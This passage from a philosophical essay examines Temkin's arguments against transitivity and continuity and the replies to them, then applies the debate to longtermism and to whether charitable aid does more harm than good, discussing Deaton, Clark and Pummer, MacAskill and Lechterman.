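This explanation shows how cycles could arise, but does not prove that they exist. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield argues that the view, on its most plausible interpretations, is necessary but not sufficient for intransitivity. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz doubts that it is even necessary. He argues that transitivity can fail while values stay fixed, if they have several dimensions that combine non-additively. Suppose three options score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three dimensions, and the better of any two is the one that scores higher on more dimensions. Even with these scores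 fixed, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

Voorhoeve accepts that the alternatives can matter but thinks that transitivity survives. He considers three ways to help:

- cure one young person of a terminal illness
- save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment
- save several billion people from a very slight impairment

Suppose we should help the 10,000 rather than the one, the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. Voorhoeve removes this cycle by describing the options more fully, so that helping the billions when nobody's life is at stake and helping them while someone is left to die are different options. The first of these is best, followed by helping the 10,000, saving the one, and then helping the billions while someone dies.

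Temkin objects to this method in the 2012 book. He argues that transitivity is useful because it lets us compare options in pairs, describing each option independently of the others, and that Voorhoeve's kind of redescription gives this up. Voorhoeve answers that the main purpose of transitivity is to avoid cases where every option is worse than another, and that his descriptions achieve this. Voorhoeve seems right about choosing from a known list of options. But his solution makes the value of helping the billions depend on what other options are available, which is a large part of what Temkin wanted to show.

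### Whether to trust the intuitions

Voorhoeve also objects that psychology explains the judgments better than any theory of value does. When two options are similar in one respect, people focus on the respect in which they differ. They therefore give too much weight to duration and too little to intensity when comparing pains of nearly equal intensity, but notice mainly the intensity when comparing torture with mosquito bites. If so, at least one judgment in the series is unreliable, although Voorhoeve does not say which.

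Temkin replies in the book that somebody must reject a particular judgment, and asks whether Voorhoeve would really prefer four years of pain at −596 to two years at −597. Voorhoeve points out that if each step lowers the pain by one unit and doubles its length, the mild pain at the end will outlast the age of the universe. He doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about such a life, or could remain the same person throughout it. Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough to get from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites, but he does not describe the pains in between.

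The depression case avoids the problem of absurdly long lives, because all the people can be alive at once. The worry about attention still applies, since neighbouring groups differ more obviously in size than in severity. People are also bad at grasping large numbers. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks this explains why we misjudge the two ends of a spectrum, because our aversion to a mild pain does not grow in proportion to its length. On his view, the very long mild pain is worse than the torture. This preserves transitivity, but those who apply the same reasoning to Lollipops for Life must accept the eighty years of agony.

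Defenders of transitivity could instead deny that every pair of adjacent outcomes has a definite ranking. If it is indeterminate whether 6,250 people at level 4 is worse than 1,250 at level 5, the chain breaks there and no cycle follows. But the number at level 4 can be raised to a million or a billion, and these defenders must say that at some step no increase would make the ranking definite.

### Money pumps and swapped pains

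A familiar argument for transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences can lose money indefinitely. Suppose someone owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They will pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. They then own A again and are three dollars poorer.

Temkin argues in the 2012 book that being open to such exploitation is not enough to make someone irrational, and Voorhoeve is sympathetic. A person who foresees the exploitation can refuse to trade. The exploitation argument also concerns what people should do with their preferences, while Temkin is asking whether outcomes can form a cycle in which each is better than the next.

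Huemer has an argument that involves no trading. Suppose, for example, that pain 2 is worse than pain 1, pain 3 is worse than pain 2, pain 4 is worse than pain 3, and pain 1 is worse than pain 4. Compare having pains 1 and 3 with having pains 2 and 4.

- Replacing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 makes each pain worse, so having 2 and 4 is worse.
- Replacing 2 with 3 and 4 with 1 also makes each pain worse, so having 1 and 3 is worse.

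The two pairs cannot each be worse than the other, so anyone who accepts the cycle must deny that replacing every part of a collection with something worse always makes the collection worse. Temkin has some reason to deny this, because he thinks many choices can each improve the outcome and yet together make it worse. But the principle is very plausible, and having to reject it is a more serious drawback than exposure to a money pump.

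### Continuity and small risks of disaster

Expected utility theory also requires continuity, an axiom that Stefánsson states in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*. For any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, there must be some probability *p*, greater than 0 and less than 1, such that getting the middle outcome for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best outcome and a chance 1 − *p* of the worst.

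Temkin challenged the continuity axiom in a 2001 paper and again in chapter 8 of *Rethinking the Good*. Suppose someone with an income of $1 million a year could gain one more dollar a year, at some risk of having no income at all. Continuity implies that the gamble is worth taking if the risk is small enough. If every dollar counted equally, the risk would have to be below about one in a million. Temkin thinks it can be reasonable to refuse the gamble however small the risk.

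A common reply is that people accept such risks whenever they cross a busy road to save a little money. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that the issue is whether refusing such risks must be unreasonable. Voorhoeve defends the axiom by arguing that we should distrust intuitions about extremely small probabilities, much as Greaves and MacAskill do in defending longtermism.

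In the 2001 paper, Temkin also uses continuity to argue against transitivity. He imagines a series of incomes that falls from over $1 million to zero, one dollar at a time. A chance of gaining a dollar can surely make up for some risk of losing one. He argues that if this is true at every step, and if we may replace any prize in a lottery with an equally good one, then by transitivity we must be willing to risk destitution for a dollar.

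Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof fails because it assumes that a lottery is worth its expected utility, from which continuity follows trivially. They supply a better proof. Suppose there are five outcomes, *a* to *e*, each slightly worse than the one before, and that *b*, *c* and *d* are each as good as an even chance of the outcomes on either side. Then *b* is as good as an even chance of *a* or *c*. Replacing *c* with an even chance of *b* or *d*, and then *d* with an even chance of *c* or *e*, gives a lottery that is as good as *b* but has a one in eight chance of *e*. With enough steps, the last outcome can be a disaster, though its probability becomes minute.

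One can keep transitivity and deny that small gains can always make up for risks of small losses. Somewhere in the series incomes stop being satisfactory, and a person might reasonably refuse any risk of crossing that line. Because the line is vague, no particular step looks like the exception. This view is possible, but its drawback is that a person just above the line would turn down a near-certain extra dollar to avoid a tiny risk of losing one.

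Rejecting continuity does little to help Temkin in the dispute about the far future. In a case Stefánsson considers, the worst outcome is an existential catastrophe, the middle one is a fantastic future, and the best is that same future with one extra minute of happy life for one person. Someone who rejects continuity here will refuse any added risk of catastrophe for the sake of that minute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, goes further and puts any reduction in that risk, however small, ahead of helping the poor. It would favour the asteroid deflector and every backup that reduced the risk at all, including those that expected value does not support.

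Temkin could limit his rejection of continuity to personal disasters such as destitution, but he can refuse long shots without rejecting it at all. Continuity requires that a gamble between given outcomes be worth taking at some probability, while recklessness requires that a gamble at any given probability be worth taking if the payoff is large enough. A theory with an upper limit on value, the kind that Beckstead and Thomas criticise, satisfies continuity without being reckless.

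### Ranking possible futures

Yeoh's 2025 essay applies Temkin's arguments to longtermism. It gives a cycle of three futures: one billion people with very good lives, two billion with slightly worse lives, and three billion with worse lives still. Each increase in population seems an improvement, yet the first future seems better than the last. Yeoh says the example is very simplified. It is unconvincing as it stands, because three billion people with nearly excellent lives may well be better than one billion. A series in the style of *Rethinking the Good* would need many more steps, ending with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

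Yeoh concludes that if transitivity fails in such cases, we may be unable to rank all possible futures on one scale of welfare. He is right, because a single cycle rules out a scale that covers every future. But we could still rank some of them. Extinction next year could be worse than a long and splendid future even if other futures form cycles. Yeoh also gives what he calls a heuristic estimate of a 20 per cent chance that Temkin's "strong intransitivity" is correct, which is more than Temkin himself was claiming by 2014.

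The essay is less accurate when it attributes fanaticism to the assumption of a single transitive scale of expected value, because a scale with an upper limit can avoid fanaticism. Temkin's objections to adding up small benefits also do not apply directly to the asteroid case, because each person in his imagined future would gain a whole life at a high level of well-being rather than a small benefit such as a lick of a lollipop.

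Temkin's writings better support Yeoh's other point. If value is essentially comparative, the ranking of two futures can change when a third becomes available, as Temkin says of two outcomes in his reply to Horta. A donor might then need to know what else the money could do before deciding whether poverty relief or asteroid defence leads to the better future. But if those are the only two options, they cannot form a cycle, and intransitivity gives the donor no reason to favour the poor.

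## When each donation helps but all of them together may harm

Temkin's Disperse Additional Burdens View, the principle about spreading burdens thinly, is central to his argument about aid, though it has little bearing on asteroids. In the 2019 article, he uses it to explain how each donor might do good while all the donors together do harm. He wanted to make sense of Deaton's claim that Singer and people like him do more harm than good by persuading others to give. In *When Helping Does More Harm Than Good*, a Templeton Foundation podcast interview about the book, Temkin recalls that he thought the claim preposterous when Deaton first put it to him.

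### Deaton's worry

Deaton compared how much aid poor countries received with how far they developed, and found no evidence of an overall benefit. He suspects that aid damages government. As Temkin presents it, the explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Money from abroad reaches the government through grants, licence fees, taxes and bribes. Aid groups also run clinics and schools that the government would otherwise have to provide.
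2. The government can therefore pursue its own plans while taxing its citizens less.
3. Citizens who pay little tax have less claim to a say in how the government spends its money. If a clinic fails them, the government can blame the aid group.
4. The government comes to answer to donors more than to citizens.
5. Lasting development requires a government that answers to its citizens, so development stalls.

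Economists make a similar argument about oil and minerals. Many countries rich in these resources have stayed poor, and according to Picchio, Deaton's preferred explanation is that their rulers do not need to tax anyone.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion, because failing to find an overall benefit from aid does not show that aid does harm. Deaton himself grants that aid has paid for roads, dams and clinics that would not otherwise exist.

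Temkin also argues that aid can do harm even when nobody is corrupt. Aid groups look for the most capable local staff and can usually pay them more than the government can, so doctors, engineers and teachers leave public service, sometimes to work as clerks or drivers. When an aid group closes its local office, staff who are used to its pay and have made contacts abroad may emigrate. The group can count the wells its engineers dug without anyone counting the public works they would otherwise have built. Temkin does not claim that the losses usually exceed the gains, and he notes that emigrants also send money home. Picchio calls the version of this argument in chapter 8 of the book a plausible conjecture.

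### The reservoir and the watch battery

Many people would answer Deaton by giving only to charities that do more good than harm. Temkin thinks this may fail because of what Parfit called an each-we dilemma, in which each person does what a theory says is best, yet together they do worse by that same theory. Fishermen face one when each does better by catching more fish, whatever the others do, but all of them lose their living once the stock collapses. Each fisherman is looking after himself, though, and Temkin needs a case in which everyone is trying to bring about the best outcome for all.

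In Temkin's example, a woman called Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in with the watch on, its battery will leak a little poison into the water supply of 1,000,000 people. Meanwhile, 30,000 other people each face the same choice with a different child.

Temkin gives no figures for the harms, so suppose for illustration that brain damage reduces a child's well-being by 100 units and that each battery reduces every water user's well-being by 0.0002 units. The table is based on 30,000 rescuers in total, which keeps the sums round.

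| | One rescue | 30,000 rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm spared to each child | 100 | 100 |
| Harm to each water user | 0.0002 | 6 |
| Total harm spared | 100 | 3 million |
| Total harm done | 200 | 6 million |

By the Disperse Additional Burdens View, Uhuru should dive in at once, because no water user will notice losing 0.0002 units and the child will otherwise lose a great deal. The other rescuers can reason the same way. But once they have all dived in, every user has lost 6 units, and Temkin thinks this result might well be worse than 30,000 children suffering brain damage.

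Readers who think 6 units is still a small loss may disagree. In their reply to the article, Clark and Pummer use numbers that make Temkin's verdict easier to accept. They suppose that each child would lose 10,000 units and that each battery takes 1 unit from every user. After 30,000 rescues, each of the million users has lost three times as much as any child would have lost.

Temkin thinks donors may be in Uhuru's position. One donation might save a life, and its effect on how a government treats any particular citizen is too small to measure. Together, millions of donations might still make the government much less responsive. Singer argued that people may have to give more because so few others give, but Temkin observes that if Deaton is right, they may have to give less because so many others do.

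### Does the dilemma count against aid or against the principle?

Anyone who simply adds up harms will reject even the first rescue, because it does 200 units of harm to prevent 100. An effective altruist who reasoned this way and believed that donations resembled these rescues would stop giving. The dilemma arises only for people who discount harms that are spread very thinly.

These people have a reason to doubt the principle as well as the aid. If Uhuru knows about the other rescuers, it seems odd for her to consider only the 0.0002 units that her battery takes from each user and ignore the 6 units that each will lose in total. Clark and Pummer cite Parfit's view that people tend to mistakenly ignore small effects on large numbers of people. They also suggest that we approve of Uhuru's dive because she is face to face with a drowning child, whatever the total effect. As with Singer's pond,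 that approval may not carry over to donors.

Temkin can appeal again to Lollipops for Life, but Clark and Pummer point out that one can refuse to accept the victim's agony without adopting his principle. Perhaps no number of licks is as good as a flourishing life, or perhaps the well-being of the worst-off counts for more.

The reservoir case also depends on giving up transitivity. Uhuru's reasoning is supposed to hold whatever the other rescuers do. One rescue is therefore better than none, two are better than one, and so on up to 30,000. If "better than" is transitive, 30,000 rescues must be better than none, but Temkin thinks they may be worse. Someone who wants to keep transitivity can say that at least one of the rescues makes the outcome worse, even though we cannot tell which.

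Clark and Pummer prove a more general result. If every outcome has a fixed degree of goodness, and there are finitely many outcomes, some outcome is at least as good as every other. Suppose the rescuers bring about that outcome. None of them could have improved on it by acting differently, because no outcome is better. So there is always a way for all of them to act rightly as individuals without doing worse together, which Temkin's dilemma rules out. He can avoid this conclusion by denying that outcomes have fixed values, as he does on the essentially comparative view, but most effective altruists do not share that view.

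### The conflict with impartiality

Clark and Pummer also argue that the Disperse Additional Burdens View conflicts with anonymity, the principle that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which person is at which level of well-being. They compare two outcomes for the same ten people.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
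| Outcome B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 |

The levels run from 1 to 10 in A and from 2 to 11 in B. At every rank, from worst-off to best-off, the person in B is better off than the person in A. If it does not matter who is at which level, B is clearly better. But the tenth person loses 8 units in a move from A to B, while each of the others loses only 2 in a move from B to A. If 8 units is a substantial burden and 2 is a small one, A is better under Temkin's principle.

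Temkin could reply that his principle holds only "in general" and concerns burdens spread over a vastly larger number of people, and that nine is not vastly more than one. But the example also works with 1,001 people at levels 1 to 1,001. If the best-off person falls to level 2 and everyone else gains 2 units, one person loses 999 units and the set of levels again moves up by one. Temkin would have to treat this as an exception and explain why the reservoir is not one too.

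Clark and Pummer conclude that the dilemma is less relevant to effective altruism than Temkin suggests, because effective altruists at least tentatively accept anonymity. This is a good reply for people who already accept anonymity. But Temkin could answer that it matters who bears a loss, because someone who falls from level 10 to level 2 has lost something that a list of levels doesn't show.

### MacAskill's defence of the best charities

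MacAskill, who was also replying to the 2019 article, mostly disputes the facts. He begins by noting that Temkin admits to offering no empirical evidence for his worries. MacAskill counts more than 150 uses of words such as "may" and "might", and objects that almost anything we do might harm someone. For example, buying goods made in a poor country could also draw skilled workers away from better uses or enrich corrupt officials. He thinks we should consider how large the possible harms and benefits are and how likely each is.

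MacAskill next argues that Deaton and other sceptics mainly discuss aid from one government to another that is meant to promote economic growth. Private donors usually support charities instead, and effective altruists mostly choose charities that work on health. MacAskill thinks it reasonable to believe either that government aid for growth has a modest positive effect or that nobody can tell. The studies cover only about 80 countries, and donors may give more to a country because it is poor, which would make aid look harmful even if it helped. The record on health is much better. Smallpox eradication has saved more than 60 million lives since 1980, and about a third of the money came from abroad. Deaton agrees about health, and Singer's reply to critics in *Boston Review* quotes him as saying there is a strong case for aid against diseases such as HIV/AIDS and smallpox.

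MacAskill adds that donors need to know about the best charities they can find, not the typical ones. His example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended. One review of bednets covered 22 randomised trials. Nets are cheap, and the foundation's surveys found more than 80 per cent of its nets still hanging six months after distribution. MacAskill concedes that nets probably contribute to insecticide resistance, and that free distribution might undermine local sellers or divert skilled staff. GiveWell had looked into these problems, and he finds no solid case that the long-run harms are significant.

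Finally, he argues that Temkin's dilemma requires a single donation to do more total harm than good. If each donation to the foundation does more good than harm, then a million such donations do too.

Most of this is persuasive, and it puts the burden of proof back on Temkin. But trials of bednets measure malaria and deaths, not whether a health ministry becomes less responsive to voters, so the evidence for the benefits is much better than the evidence that the political harms are small. In *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, another reply to the 2019 article, Theodore Lechterman compares this way of judging charities to judging sugar only by the energy and satisfaction people feel in the few hours after eating it, which would make it seem an excellent food. He would judge charities partly by their effects on a country's institutions, and he thinks the best use of money at present may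 be research into how to measure those effects.

### If harm is not proportional to giving

MacAskill's last step assumes that the harm of a million donations is a million times the harm of one. He mentions that harms might multiply while benefits only add up, but says he sees no reason why they should. Deaton's explanation suggests one. A government still depends on its taxpayers when a hundredth of its revenue comes from abroad, but depends on them much less when half does. Temkin says in the Templeton interview that most of his worries concern very poor countries where aid is large relative to the economy.

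Suppose, again only for illustration, that each donation does 1 unit of good and that the total harm in units is the square of the number of donations divided by 10,000.

| Donations | Total good | Total harm | Net effect | Harm added by one more donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 625 | +1,875 | about 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | +2,500 | about 1 |
| 7,500 | 7,500 | 5,625 | +1,875 | about 1.5 |
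| 12,000 | 12,000 | 14,400 | −2,400 | about 2.4 |

At 7,500 donations, aid as a whole still does more good than harm, but one more donation would do more harm than good. Donors who know only that the programme has worked well so far will therefore give too much. Donors who work out the effect of one more gift will stop at about 5,000 donations, and they can do this without giving up additive aggregation. The danger of giving too much is therefore real, but it isn't an each-we dilemma.

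A dilemma does arise if the harm comes all at once. Suppose 10,000 donors can each do 1 unit of good, but once 5,000 of them give, the government stops answering to its citizens, which does 12,000 units of harm. If everyone gives, the net loss is 2,000 units. A single donor who withdraws removes 1 unit of good without reducing the harm, so each has a reason to keep giving. Yet the overall outcome would have been better if only 4,999 had given.

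Clark and Pummer accept that dilemmas of this kind can occur. In their example, two people achieve nothing if neither acts, do harm if only one acts, and do a great deal of good if both act. If one does nothing, the other should do nothing too. The two people can solve the problem by agreeing on a plan, and so could the 10,000 donors.

This version fits Deaton's worry better than the reservoir case does, because it does not depend on a disputed principle about small burdens. It also implies that a single donor to a country whose government is already unresponsive may do little further damage. An organisation whose advice moves thousands of donors' money cannot reason this way, because it may be able to push a country over the threshold or keep it below. But nobody in this exchange shows that bednet charities have brought any country near such a threshold.

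### When Deaton is right

Temkin returns to the dilemma in chapter 12 and answers further objections to Deaton's worry in chapter 13. One objection is that Deaton's evidence concerns official aid, which comes from governments or bodies such as the World Bank, while Temkin mostly discusses charities. According to Picchio, Temkin answers in a footnote that most development economists would see only a difference of degree between the two. Temkin bases this on his own survey of the literature and cites no supporting work.

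Deaton gives some support to Temkin's answer. He suggests that schools and clinics run by charities may free up money for the government, and that governments find ways to tax charities or divert their funds. Picchio thinks this is possible but hardly decisive, because charities provide only 25 to 30 per cent of what rich countries transfer to poor ones, and Deaton's main concern is growth. Deaton makes an exception for health, although he worries that separate campaigns against single diseases may make it harder to build a general health service.

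Picchio therefore complains that Temkin spends the last third of the book asking what follows if Deaton is right, instead of asking *when* Deaton is right. The second question is better because Deaton could be right about budget support to a dictator and wrong about bednets in a democracy. It also suits the rest of the book. In a passage that Cowen quotes on Marginal Revolution, Temkin warns that aid can enrich and empower the people who caused the suffering, and so encourage them to cause more. That danger depends on who controls the area where the aid arrives.

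The large cuts that the United States made to its foreign aid in 2025 provide a rough test of Deaton's explanation. If aid had been replacing public spending, some governments should have responded by paying for health services themselves, though others may have been too poor to do so. This response would confirm only the first step of his explanation. It will take years to find out whether governments then taxed their citizens more and became more responsive to them. The cuts also affect the case for nets. MacAskill relied on GiveWell's analyses from 2018 and earlier, which allowed for the chance that other funders would have paid for the same nets. Where those funders have withdrawn, a donation is less likely to displace their money and may achieve more.

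### People in need now

Temkin takes Deaton's worry seriously but does not follow his advice to stop giving direct aid to the poorest countries. In the 2019 article, he points out that these countries already have bad governments. If donors withdraw, people will suffer now on the chance that their rulers become more responsive later. Temkin accepts that this gamble might have the higher expected value even if it would probably fail, because success could spare far more people from need for decades. In that case, he says, effective altruism would endorse Deaton's advice, but he would still be reluctant to "sacrifice the current needy on the altar of need minimization".

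His later response to the asteroid deflector is similar, but it seems more convincing because the deflector's chance of success is so tiny. If ending aid had a 40 per cent chance of freeing a whole country from poverty, continuing it would be much harder to defend, since the people who would otherwise grow up poor have claims too. Deaton's advice is open to doubt mainly because nobody knows whether the chance is close to that high.

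Temkin's own giving reflects this uncertainty. He says in the Templeton interview that he still supports Oxfam, Doctors Without Borders and three of GiveWell's four top-rated charities. But he now gives more to work on human rights, trafficking and refugees, and pays more attention to poor people in countries such as the United States, where he thinks aid is less likely to weaken the government. He doubts that giving cash directly to the poor avoids Deaton's worry, because a government can tax the cash. Lechterman adds that people who can rely on money from abroad have less reason to make demands on the state.

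Lechterman would rather effective altruists spent a few years trying to change one of the international rules that keep countries poor. His examples include laws that let dictators sell their countries' natural resources, patent rules that keep essential medicines out of reach, and trade policies that hurt poor farmers. Such reforms could help far more people than any charity. He admits that the political will may be lacking and that the benefits would probably come too late for people suffering now.

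Lechterman also asks why Temkin should put poverty first. If aid is so uncertain, a pluralist might conclude that the reasons to prevent human extinction outweigh the rest. Lechterman answers that people in rich countries owe the poor a special duty of justice, because they benefit from unfair global rules and from past conquest and exploitation. This gives Temkin a reason to favour the poor over people who may never exist, and it does not depend on comparing expected values. But repairing this injustice may require reforming the rules as well as giving aid, so the duty does not determine how a donor should divide money between reform and aid.
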